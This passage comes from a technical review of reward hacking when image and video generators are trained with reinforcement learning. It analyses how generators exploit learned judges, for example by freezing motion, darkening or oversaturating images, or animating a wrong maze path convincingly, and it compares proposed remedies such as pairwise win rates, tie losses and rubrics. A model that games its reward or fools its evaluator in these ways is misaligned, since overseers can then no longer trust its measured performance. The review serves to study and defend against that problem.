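| Composite | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| VideoReward, motion score | 98% | 11% | 7% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% |
| Motion-aware reward (proposed) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The composite measures whether the edit follows the instruction, preserves the source video, and stays consistent over time. The consistency part rewards similarity between neighbouring frames, and freezing the video makes those frames identical. Without the consistency part, an altered copy came first 62 per cent of the time.

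In the first column, a reward that chose at random would pick an altered candidate 75 per cent of the time, because three of the four candidates are altered. VideoScore is close to that rate, and its pairwise results are close to 50 per cent, so it seems mostly insensitive to the change. The composite and VideoReward's motion score do tend to rate videos with less motion higher, which is a problem for anyone using VideoReward's motion score to discourage stillness. This may not apply to LongCat-Video, whose developers fine-tuned their version on other data.

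In a study with 500 votes, 25 human raters saw two clips side by side and chose the one that better carried out the instruction. They preferred the original to the every-second-frame copy in 96 per cent of votes and to the every-fourth-frame copy in 98 per cent. They also preferred it in every vote against a third kind of fake, whose movement came from an unrelated video. The composite agreed with the majority of raters on only 32 per cent of these pairs.

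The composite had looked like a good reward on ordinary edits, though, where its correlation with human quality ratings was 0.55, almost the same as the motion-aware reward's 0.57. Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in judges of text answers.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 score each clip from 1 to 7. Frozen clips averaged 3.71, the originals 5.29, and the every-second-frame copies 5.38. Claude scored the clips individually, while the human raters compared them, which might partly explain the difference in their performance. The researchers didn't test an AI judge that saw both clips together.

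Training against the biased rewards could then remove motion. Fine-tuning UniVideo, a video editing model, on the composite cut motion by 61 per cent among clips that had real movement to begin with, even though the edits scored better on a measure of how well they matched their instructions. The motion-aware reward beat the composite on every one of these clips, but the reported p-value of 0.016 implies that there were only six. On a second model, CogVideoX-2b, the composite increased motion by 19 per cent while VideoScore reduced it by 42 per cent, so a reward's bias doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Selecting the best of several ordinary UniVideo outputs caused no comparable loss of motion, perhaps because none of the candidates was as still as the altered copies.

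The motion-aware reward receives the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. Researchers trained it on pairs in which the original should score higher than a copy with less motion, and on others in which it should score higher than a copy with randomly shifted and rotated frames. The second kind keeps the reward from favouring all movement indiscriminately. Without those pairs, it scored the original above the jittery copy only 53 per cent of the time, about chance. Without the extra input, it scored the original above the every-second-frame copy only 47 per cent of the time. When Li, Gao and colleagues used the reward for fine-tuning, motion rose by 1 per cent on UniVideo and 9 per cent on CogVideoX-2b. The reward still scores one clip at a time, so in this case better inputs and training pairs fixed the problem without a judge that compares clips.

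### Animations checked by three voting judges

A vision-language model can also check a video against specific requirements, but asking it a single broad question may not be enough. In *Wan-R1* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL judged whether a generated video showed the correct way through a maze. The generator learned to show a figure moving smoothly and confidently along the wrong path, and the judge gave these videos high scores. Unlike the earlier hacks, which removed motion, this one produced convincing motion.

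*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. The policy is a language model that writes Python code to animate a described scene, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. The training program runs the code and shows the resulting video to three vision-language models, which answer 4 to 12 true-or-false questions about the scene, such as whether a particle visibly slows down as it rises. The reward is 1 only if the answer to every question is true, as decided by a majority vote of the three models. Code that fails to run gets no reward. A fourth model, not used in training, judges the final tests.

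After supervised training, the 7-billion-parameter policy passed 4.4 per cent of the tests according to this fourth model, and reinforcement learning raised that to 11.1 per cent. The pass rate according to human raters rose by a similar proportion, from 6.1 to 15.8 per cent. Agreement between the model and the raters barely changed, going from 88.2 to 88.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of reward hacking. The rise in the human pass rate supports this conclusion better than the agreement figures do, because when most animations are bad, a judge can agree with people fairly often just by rejecting most of them.

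The fourth judge was clearly more reliable when it was given the video than when it was given only the code. In a test on animations made by another language model, it agreed with people 87.8 per cent of the time with the video and 69.1 per cent with the code alone. People rejected 15 per cent of the animations it accepted from the video and 38 per cent of those it accepted from the code.

Voting's contribution is less clear, because Wang and colleagues report no run against a single vision-language judge, which would have shown whether the vote prevented hacking. On the same animations, each of the three training judges disagreed with people about 16 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong about 7 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but voting wouldn't help if they all made the same errors. Hacking may also have been absent because the policy had less freedom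 than a video generator, since it could change the picture only by writing code that runs, or because training was too short. Reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps, and three of the six successful hacks in the planted-bias experiments on rubrics began later than that.

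## Replacing scores with win rates in image generation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the drift in image generators' colour and lighting largely to how GRPO treats nearly equal scores. They replaced the scores with win rates from a judge that compares images in pairs. They also converted an ordinary reward model's scores into win rates, which helps separate the effect of the conversion from that of a new judge.

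### Oversaturated and dark images

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images per prompt. The reward came from HPSv2, a much smaller predecessor of HPSv3, in one run and from UnifiedReward, a vision-language model, in another. Both scored each image separately.

The HPSv2 score kept rising during training, but the images became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark as the score rose. Wang and colleagues also added HPSv2's score to one from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. This reduced the oversaturation but didn't eliminate it.

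The researchers evaluated the trained generators with PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, common measures of image quality that they had not used in training. The HPSv2-trained generator beat the original on all three, even though its images tended to be oversaturated. Higher scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that another method avoids the same hack.

The HPSv2-trained generator's score fell from 61.30 to 58.77 on UniGenBench, a test of prompt following that Wang and colleagues built. Each of the test's 600 prompts has one to five requirements, such as the position of an object or the words on a sign, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether the image meets them. On a sample of 400 checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83 per cent of the time. But the test mostly measures content, so an unnaturally dark picture with all the right objects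 could still score well.

### The illusory advantage

Images made for the same prompt often look alike, so a reward model may give them almost identical scores. GRPO then divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns trivial differences into large advantages. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and argue that it makes the generator optimize for noise and small biases in the reward model. Consistent with this explanation, HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and images deteriorated sooner in training with HPSv2. But this compares only two reward models, which differ in many other ways.

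*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two groups of four images. One group scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the other 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The gaps in the second group are ten times smaller and may be only noise, but both groups get exactly the same advantages.

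Wang and colleagues' solution, Pref-GRPO, has a judge compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its GRPO reward. Win rates can range from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation is much larger than that of the clustered scores. Wang and colleagues say this directly suppresses the amplification of small score gaps.

That doesn't follow, because GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too. The calculation below, which is not from either paper, applies the GRPO formula to two groups of hypothetical scores before and after conversion to win rates.

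| Rewards for four images | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Scores 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| The same scores as win rates: 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Scores 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.803 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 |
| The same scores as win rates: 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Converting the evenly spaced scores to win rates doesn't change the advantages. It makes the gaps between rewards hundreds of times larger, but the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Wang and colleagues correctly show that the size of the update contains a factor of one over the standard deviation. But the rewards' distances from their mean shrink along with the standard deviation, so the average squared advantage is always 1 unless all the rewards are equal.

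Converting scores to win rates limits the influence of outliers. When the top score is 0.803, conversion lowers that image's advantage from 1.73 to 1.34. In a group of eight, a single outlier can get an advantage of up to 2.65 from its score but only 1.53 from its win rate. If a generator occasionally produces an image that the reward model scores far too high, conversion weakens the push towards that image. The image still ranks first, so training reinforces it most.

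A judge that compares images directly doesn't automatically solve the problem of small gaps either. If eight images were equally good and the judge picked each winner at random, the win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ranking. GRPO would divide by their standard deviation and turn these chance differences into advantages of the usual size. A pairwise judge improves the signal from similar images only if it orders them more accurately than the scores do.

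### Reducing hacking without win rates

If dividing by a small standard deviation were the main cause of hacking, leaving out the division should prevent most of it. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another open image generator. One set of runs rewarded images for accurately displaying the text requested in the prompt. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 served as outside measures of quality.

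| Training for 600 steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 8.11 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.92 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 8.32 |
| Without the division, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.92 | 9.75 |

Removing the division recovered 40 per cent of the loss on PickScore, 32 per cent on ImageReward and 13 per cent on HPSv3. He and colleagues also used performance on GenEval, a test of whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, as the reward. In that version, HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 with the division and to 6.91 without it. They conclude that removing the division helps but is not enough on its own. Their rewards checked for specific text or objects, so the division might matter more when the reward is a learned preference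 model such as HPSv2. Still, these results suggest that the division contributes to hacking but is probably not the main cause.

GARDO, the method He and colleagues propose, uses win rates to detect suspicious images and keeps the original score as the reward. It compares an image's win rate within the batch under the training reward with its average win rate under two other reward models. If the training reward ranks the image much higher than the others do, GARDO applies a KL penalty to it. Only about 10 per cent of images need the penalty. GARDO also updates the reference model during training and gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. ImageReward is one of the two models used for detection, so GARDO's result on it is not independent evidence. However, PickScore and HPSv3 scores also stayed at about their original levels.

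Sun and colleagues also keep the scores, but they make large gaps count for more. If Δ is the distance between an image's score and the group mean, its advantage before scaling is

sign(Δ) · |Δ|^(1 + γ)

where γ is a positive constant. The program then scales the advantages using the standard deviation across the whole batch, so a group with nearly equal scores gets only a weak update. In the hypothetical group whose top score is 0.803, GRPO pushes the generator towards the best image 2.9 times as strongly as it pushes it away from the worst. With γ = 1, this ratio would rise to 8.3, while conversion to win rates would lower it to 1.

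Training FLUX.1-dev on a combination of HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores with DanceGRPO, another image version of GRPO, lowered its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54. With the same rewards and Sun and colleagues' way of computing advantages, the score was 0.67. Their method gives outliers more influence and Pref-GRPO gives them less, yet both groups of researchers report less hacking. Sun and colleagues' approach makes sense if a very high score usually means a better image, since converting scores to win rates would then discard useful information. Conversion is safer if such scores usually come from exploits. These experiments don't settle which is more common.

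Other researchers have reduced hacking by changing other parts of training. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) attributes the failure to GRPO's clipping rule. Generators trained with a corrected rule and ordinary scores earned higher gold scores at similar proxy scores. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that applying the training objective at all 40 denoising steps caused severe hacking within a few iterations. Applying it at only some steps, mostly early ones where the image is still very noisy, slowed the hacking.

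Other methods directly reduce the influence of groups with similar scores. Xu and colleagues discard prompts for which the original generator's images all score nearly the same. SuperFlow, one of the methods Liu and colleagues survey, generates fewer images for such prompts and more for prompts whose images vary widely in score.

A reward model that keeps its scores more spread out may not produce better results. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image editor against two pointwise judges under the same settings. By step 300, the standard deviation of scores within groups had fallen by 50.5 per cent with EditScore-72B and by only 14.9 per cent with the paper's own judge. Yet the resulting editors scored almost the same on the ImgEdit benchmark, at 4.51 and 4.52 respectively. This comparison measured editing performance and didn't test specifically for hacking,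 but it gives little support to the idea that shrinking score gaps do much harm.

### Converted scores or a better judge?

Wang and colleagues' most informative experiment kept UnifiedReward as the judge and only converted its scores to win rates. The table compares this with training on the scores themselves and with the full method, which uses a native pairwise judge.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore |
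|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 |
| Scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 |
| Native pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 |

On UniGenBench, converting scores to win rates added 0.70 points and the new judge added another 5.14. Conversion therefore accounts for 12 per cent of the improvement over training on scores, compared with 26 per cent on GenEval. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, so the effect of conversion on either benchmark could be partly chance.

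The main evidence for conversion is a set of example images from Wang and colleagues in which it greatly reduced the drift toward dark images. They conclude that relative comparison is "the key stabilizing factor". These examples are better evidence for conversion than the full method's results, because the judge was the same with and without conversion. But Wang and colleagues don't measure how dark the images became or report human ratings of them, so the size of the effect is unclear. Conversion might have reduced the drift by limiting the influence of outliers, if some dark images scored far above the rest of their groups. The explanation based on small score gaps doesn't work, because conversion leaves their influence essentially unchanged.

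The generator that drifted dark has the lowest UnifiedReward score of the three trained ones, so making images darker isn't the best way to raise this score. Training on the scores may therefore have led the generator to a poor exploit when better ones were available. The result also means that converting scores to win rates probably didn't reduce the drift just by making training less effective at raising the reward.

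Most of the gain on prompt following came with the native pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think. This model takes two images together as input, but it also reasons before giving a verdict and was trained differently from UnifiedReward, so any of these differences could be responsible. Compared with training on UnifiedReward's scores, the largest improvements on UniGenBench were 12.69 points for text in images and 12.04 for logical reasoning. Style improved by only 2.30 points and grammar by 0.84. A judge that reasons might be particularly good at detecting a misspelled sign or an effect without its cause, even if it looked at one image at a time.

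Bai and colleagues' judge allows a rough comparison because it reasons but scores each image separately. It lists criteria for the image, checks them one by one, and then gives a score. When they trained FLUX.1-dev against it, the generator's GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.73, or 7 points out of 100. Pref-GRPO gained 7.6 points with the same generator. The training settings differed, including the number of images per prompt, so the small difference between these gains means little. The two gains suggest that much of Pref-GRPO's improvement could come from a more capable judge, whether or not it compares images. Bai and colleagues trained their judge on preference pairs, but it scored the two images in each pair independently.

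Other evidence suggests that some older reward models are too weak for this kind of task. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models score an image's correct caption above an incorrect one. Guessing would be right half the time. HPSv2 was right 54.2 per cent of the time on Winoground, which tests how objects and descriptions fit together, and exactly 50 per cent on WhatsUp, which tests positions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, got 83.4 and 97.0 per cent. A judge that can't tell whether a cat is above or below a table can't train a generator to place it correctly, and converting the judge's scores to ranks won't help.

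Su and colleagues then improved a pointwise reward model by adding training pairs with the same image and different captions. Using it for reinforcement learning raised GenEval results by an average of 5.5 per cent and beat training with HPSv3. A scalar reward can therefore be improved for training generators to follow prompts, without comparing images during that training. They didn't test UnifiedReward or UnifiedReward-Think, so the result doesn't show which part of the new judge helped Pref-GRPO.

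*ReinDriveGen* (2026) compares pointwise and pairwise rewards more directly. The researchers used a pairwise judge to train a generator of driving scenes for 200 steps on five unusual situations, including a vehicle rolling over. They then replaced the judge with a model that scored each image alone and left the other settings unchanged. The pointwise reward led to limited improvement and sometimes produced artefacts from reward hacking, while the pairwise reward gave vehicles better shapes, textures and lighting. The evidence is again a set of example images, and the two reward models may have differed in accuracy as well as in format.

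Xu and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained two vision-language reward models with the same architecture, one on pairwise preferences and the other on human ratings from 1 to 5. Both then scored images individually during reinforcement learning. In the examples they show, the model trained on ratings led to better textures and fewer artefacts. They suggest this is because ratings record how good an image is, while preferences record only which of two is better. But the annotators' instructions also differed. Those comparing pairs had to consider the match with the prompt first, while those rating single images assessed only quality and fidelity. The experiment doesn't test a judge that sees competing images together, but it is a reason not to assume that comparisons always make better training data.

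### Noise and cost

Wang and colleagues tested how well their method tolerates mistakes by randomly reversing 10 per cent of the pairwise verdicts. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 from training on UnifiedReward scores. GenEval fell only from 70.53 to 70.12. This is good evidence that the method tolerates occasional random errors. It is much weaker evidence about reward hacking, because a policy can't learn to exploit errors that are independent of what it produces. If the judge always preferred the darker of two similar images, its errors would favour the same kind of image each time and wouldn't average out.

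They also added a CLIP score to the pairwise reward. The UniGenBench score rose slightly, to 70.02, while all four measures of image quality fell a little. They saw no obvious reward hacking, so a pairwise reward may make it safer to add a scalar reward, though this result comes from a single combination.

Comparing every pair in a group of G images takes G(G − 1)/2 judgements, while scoring each image takes only G. Wang and colleagues measured how long it took to compute the rewards at each training step, with four GPUs running the judge and four others training the generator.

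| Images per prompt | Scoring requests | Scoring time | Pairwise requests | Pairwise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | – | – | 264 | 14 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

With groups of eight, the reported improvement seems worth the extra four seconds per step. But Bai and colleagues often used 24 images per prompt, which would require 1,104 comparisons on the same basis. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for groups of 16, this would take about 50 seconds per step. The added time is one reason He and colleagues object to the method. The number of requests also implies that the judge saw each pair only once. Checking both orders, to cancel any preference for the image shown first, would double the number of comparisons.

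### A cleaner comparison

A better experiment would use the same vision-language model to score images in some runs and compare them in others, with the same training data and the same opportunity to reason in both roles. The first run would use the model's scores in ordinary GRPO, the second would use them without dividing by the standard deviation, the third would convert them to win rates, and the fourth would use the model's pairwise verdicts. Comparing the first three runs would show how much the results depend on how the scores are processed, and comparing the last two would show whether showing the model two images together helps.

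The generator, prompts and number of images would also need to stay the same, and each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds. Researchers would have to compare the generators at similar KL divergences as well as after the same number of steps, in case one reward moved the generator further. Blind human ratings could show which images people prefer. Researchers could also calculate brightness and saturation from the pixels and plot them over the whole run to see whether win rates prevented the drift or only delayed it.

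## Comparative and scalar rewards for video models

Video experiments have used a wider range of rewards than the image experiments. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao et al., 2025) has the judge compare each output with a reference. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) keeps a scalar reward model but trains it to give good videos similar scores. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li et al., 2026) also keeps a scalar reward, but calculates it from a written rubric. *Oracle-RLAIF* (Shi, Glatt et al., 2025) trains a model that answers questions about videos instead of generating them, and uses a ranker in place of a reward model.

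| | The judge receives | The policy trains on | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardDance | An output and a reference from the starting model | Probability that the output is better | Human ratings of how well outputs match their prompts |
| SoliReward | One video | A score | Automatic measures of human figures and motion quality |
| RewardVerse | One video and a rubric | A weighted score | VBench |
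| Oracle-RLAIF | Five answers to one question | The answers' ranks | Accuracy on question-answering benchmarks |

All four groups present their method as a remedy for reward hacking, or at least as less prone to it. But none of them plots the reward against an outside measure of quality over the course of training, as Gao and colleagues did, so their evidence about hacking is indirect.

### A judge that answers "yes"

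RewardDance's judge is a vision-language model that receives a prompt, two outputs and a list of criteria. It is instructed to judge whether the second output is better than the first, and the reward is the probability that its next word is "yes". Wu and colleagues choose references by generating up to 16 candidates per prompt with the starting model, having the judge compare them in pairs, and keeping the ones that win most often. During training, the judge compares each new output only with a reference chosen this way.

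Because its reward is a probability and not just a verdict, RewardDance can pass the reward's gradient back into the generator's weights. It does this with the ReFL algorithm instead of GRPO.

The fixed reference also affects the strength of the training signal. If p is the probability of "yes", its gradient with respect to the judge's log-odds is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when the output and the reference are evenly matched to 0.0099 when p reaches 0.99. Once an output clearly beats its reference, it has little left to gain, much as with the relative target in CoRe. This could slow reward hacking even if the judge is no harder to fool than a pointwise one.

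Wu and colleagues trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters. For images, human raters checked whether the output showed the key elements of the prompt. For video, the raters compared the trained generator's clips with the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons the trained generator won minus the percentage it lost.

| Judge's parameters | Accuracy on outside image pairs | Seedream 3.0 images, out of 100 | Seedance 1.0 video, wins minus losses |
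|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 74.1 | – |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 74.9 | +28 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 75.3 | +32 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 79.5 | +41 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 81.6 | +45 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 84.8 | +49 |

Larger judges clearly gave better results, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit. A judge's accuracy on pairs held out from its training data predicted results less well than its size did. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 65.4 per cent on those pairs, below the 2-billion-parameter judge's 69.4 per cent, but it trained a much better image generator.

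Comparison had a smaller effect than judge size. Wu and colleagues tested comparison only on images, with three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge. The first produced a scalar score for a single image, the second gave a "yes" probability for a single image, and the third gave a "yes" probability for an image beside its reference. Seedream scored 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6 with these judges, and FLUX.1-dev scored 70.8, 71.6 and 73.0. Adding the reference therefore raised Seedream's score by 0.6 points and FLUX.1-dev's by 1.4, while increasing the judge from 1 to 26 billion parameters raised them by 9.9 and 2.9.

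A poor reference could cancel the benefit. In a separate test on Seedream, references from the top two of 16 candidates gave a score of 83.6, two unselected candidates gave 82.7, and the bottom two gave 80.6. Most of the difference between the top and bottom scores therefore came from avoiding bad references.

Because these ratings come from humans, they are better evidence than most of the automatic scores in this field, but they cover only agreement with the prompt. Wu and colleagues leave motion and aesthetics to future work, so the ratings wouldn't show the loss of motion seen in other video generators.

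### Why reward variance isn't a measure of hacking

The claim that RewardDance resists hacking is based on the variance of the reward late in training, which Wu and colleagues calculated over windows of 1,000 training iterations. The variance shrank early with the small judges but stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter judge. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed into uniform, high-scoring outputs, and high variance as proof that it hasn't.

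Variance measures how much the judge's scores differ, not whether they are right. It can be tiny after successful training, for example when every output really is better than its reference and the judge gives probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99. It can also be large while the generator is hacking its reward. If half the outputs contain some trick that scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.275.

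A window of 1,000 iterations also mixes many prompts. If some prompts have much stronger references than others, the rewards will vary even when the generator always makes the same picture for a given prompt. A larger judge that distinguishes prompts more finely could produce more variance for this reason alone.

Wu and colleagues show that the judges with higher late variance also trained generators that people rated more highly. But those judges were larger and mostly more accurate, so the correlation doesn't establish that variance tracks hacking. They also report that a 2-billion-parameter "yes" judge kept more variance than a scalar reward model of the same size, but the two variances are hard to compare directly because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and a scalar score has no fixed scale. Bai and colleagues' image-editing results are another reason to doubt that score spread matters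 much.

In a better test, people would rate outputs from several points in a training run on quality and movement as well as agreement with the prompt.

### Ties between good videos

Lian and colleagues see a danger in large score differences among good videos. The Bradley-Terry loss compares good videos with bad ones but doesn't limit how much one good video can outscore another. A reward model may therefore give a few good videos extremely high scores because of some shortcut feature, which a generator will then learn to reproduce.

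Their annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on one criterion at a time. In a trial, five annotators agreed with each other more on these marks than on comparisons between two videos, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.49 against 0.35. This goes against the usual view that people find comparisons easier. The researchers then made 350,000 pairs of a passed and a failed video, often from different prompts, and 150,000 pairs of two passed videos, which they treated as ties.

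Let Δ be the first video's score minus the second's. For a pair with a winner, the loss is the usual −log sigmoid(Δ). For a tie, it is the average of the losses for each possible winner:

−½ log sigmoid(Δ) − ½ log sigmoid(−Δ) = log(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2))

The tie term is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. Its slope is sigmoid(Δ) − ½, which is close to Δ/4 for small gaps and never exceeds one half. The term therefore pulls two good videos' scores together, but the correction stays limited even when the gap is very large.

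Suppose a good video with a shortcut feature scores 6, an ordinary good one scores 2 and a bad one scores 0. Comparing the first video with the bad one raises its score, but the gradient is only 0.0025 because the pair is already in the right order. The tie with the ordinary good video lowers its score, with a gradient of 0.48. Without ties, these comparisons would never lower it.

The tie term matters in GRPO training only if it changes the relative spacing of the scores, since GRPO cancels any change in overall scale. It can change the spacing when a group contains both good and bad videos. In a group of eight with two bad videos scored 0, five ordinary good ones scored 2 and a shortcut video scored 6, the shortcut video gets an advantage of +2.31 and the ordinary good ones get zero. If training with ties had reduced the 6 to 2.5, the shortcut video would get +1.02, the ordinary good ones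 +0.48 and the bad ones −1.71. The update would then favour all the good videos and push harder against the bad ones. Lian and colleagues observed one of these effects in their own runs, where the top-ranked videos had smaller advantages.

If all eight videos are good, however, the ties may shrink every gap by the same factor, which would remove the benefit. The ties also constrain scores only for videos like those in the training data, so a generator can still find a shortcut that no annotator has seen.

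Lian and colleagues tested the method by training HunyuanVideo, Tencent's open video generator, with DanceGRPO for up to 500 steps. They rewarded undistorted subjects and plausible physics. They evaluated the results with VBench-2.0's human fidelity score, which covers anatomy, clothes and identity, and with VideoAlign's motion quality score.

| Reward | Human fidelity | VideoAlign motion quality |
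|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward without ties | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| SoliReward, ties between good videos and between bad ones | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| SoliReward, ties between good videos only | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Ties between good videos helped on both measures, although they barely raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, from 77.6 to 78.3 per cent. Extra data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the version with ties between bad videos had 150,000 more pairs and did worse. Lian and colleagues think those ties hurt because two failed videos can be bad to very different degrees.

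The tie term also raised human fidelity from 0.867 to 0.886 in a simpler reward model. Like RewardDance, this model uses the probability of "yes" as its score, but it scores one video at a time. The gain in a second model makes the effect of the tie term more convincing than a single comparison would.

These results are weaker evidence about hacking. About 80 per cent of the fidelity gain in the main comparison came from identity, which measures whether a person still looks the same later in the clip. A person who moves less will tend to score better on it. VideoAlign's motion score can't rule out reduced movement, since it rarely scored moving originals above frozen copies in Li, Gao and colleagues' test. Lian and colleagues report no separate measure of how much the videos move, so the reward might have encouraged stillness along with better anatomy. With the "yes" reward model, the gain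 was spread more evenly over anatomy, clothes and identity, so this is less of a concern there.

Lian and colleagues also found that adding a cross-entropy loss, which trains the reward model to classify videos as passes or fails, narrowed the average score gap between good and bad videos from 3.72 to 2.97. Training with this version lowered human fidelity from 0.900 to 0.883. They attribute the drop to the smaller gap, but GRPO rescales scores, so it would cancel out a uniform 20 per cent reduction. The extra loss more likely changed the order or relative spacing of similar videos' scores.

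Lian and colleagues also warn that ties suit only some criteria. If two videos pass a check for deformed limbs, there may be nothing left to correct in either, but two videos that pass a check for beauty could still differ greatly in how beautiful they are. Calling those two equal would teach the reward model to ignore the difference.

### Scalar drift and written rubrics

Tang and colleagues want scores to spread out more. They use "scalar drift" to describe two faults in judges that give a video a single number without explicit criteria. Such a judge may give nearly every video a similar score, and its scale may shift when the prompt or instructions are reworded.

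The first fault appeared in a test where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 240 videos from 1 to 5. When the model wrote its score as text, the standard deviation was only 0.20, and 182 of 240 test pairs ended in ties. Ties like these leave GRPO with little to train on.

Computing the expected score from the model's token probabilities removes nearly all ties, leaving only one in 240 pairs. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the tokens "3", "4" and "5". If the model writes its score as text, the most likely score is 4. The expected score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2, which can change even when the most likely token doesn't.

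Tang and colleagues then added a rubric, which had different effects on different measures:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.258 | 0.471 |
| Average gap within a pair | 0.168 | 0.216 |
| Pairs in the right order | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| Average excess over human scores | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The spread of scores grew by 83 per cent, but the gap within pairs grew by only 29 per cent, and the judge ordered pairs slightly less accurately. The drop in accuracy amounts to about nine pairs and could be chance, but there is no sign that the wider spread made the judge better at telling good videos from bad ones. GRPO would rescale the wider scores anyway.

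Training the judge made a much larger difference. In the full system, one model first writes five weighted criteria from the prompt and the aspect of quality being judged. It does this before seeing the video, so it can't make the criteria more lenient for a bad one. It then scores the video on each criterion using token probabilities, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores. Training used 480 preference pairs, 30 for each of 16 aspects such as lighting, action and pacing.

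The training rewards a rubric for leading the preferred video to score higher than the other. A scorer trained on that reward could hack it by exaggerating every difference, so in the second stage Tang and colleagues train the scorer to match the size of the gap in human ratings instead. The judge's correlation with human scores on the 240 videos rose from 0.24 to 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. On a larger test, the full method reached 0.53, while training on the same pairs without rubrics reached 0.44, so the rubrics seem to help once the model has learned to use them.

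Tang and colleagues then trained Wan2.2-A14B, a newer model in the Wan family, with GRPO on visual quality only. One run used their own reward and the other used VideoReward, with the same settings.

| VBench measure | No training | VideoReward | RewardVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| Average of six quality measures | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| Average of three text measures | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
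| Human action | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| Subject consistency | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.894 |

Training with VideoReward improved imaging quality but made other things worse, especially how well the videos matched their prompts. Training with RewardVerse improved imaging quality slightly more, without those losses. Tang and colleagues conclude that RewardVerse is less prone to hacking. The result is consistent with that conclusion, because hacking tends to produce narrow gains with losses elsewhere. But the differences in quality are small, there was only one run per reward, and no people rated the videos. The results also don't report the amount of motion separately, and the test clips had only 17 frames. VideoReward might have been a worse guide to prompt matching from the start of training, which could explain the poorer matching without any hacking.

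This experiment compares two scalar rewards, and Tang and colleagues didn't train a generator against a pairwise judge. They rejected that option partly because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even with a rubric, changed its preference in 56 per cent of pairs when they swapped the order of the videos. That is a serious fault in this judge, but it isn't inherent in pairwise judging.

*ReinDriveGen*, the driving-scene study, avoids it by design. Its judge processes each pair of images in both orders, producing the numbers s₁₂ and s₂₁, and calculates

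P(first is better) = sigmoid((s₁₂ − s₂₁)/2)

Swapping the images turns P into 1 − P, so the verdict can't depend on their order. If the judge merely favours whichever image comes first, the two numbers are equal, so P is one half.

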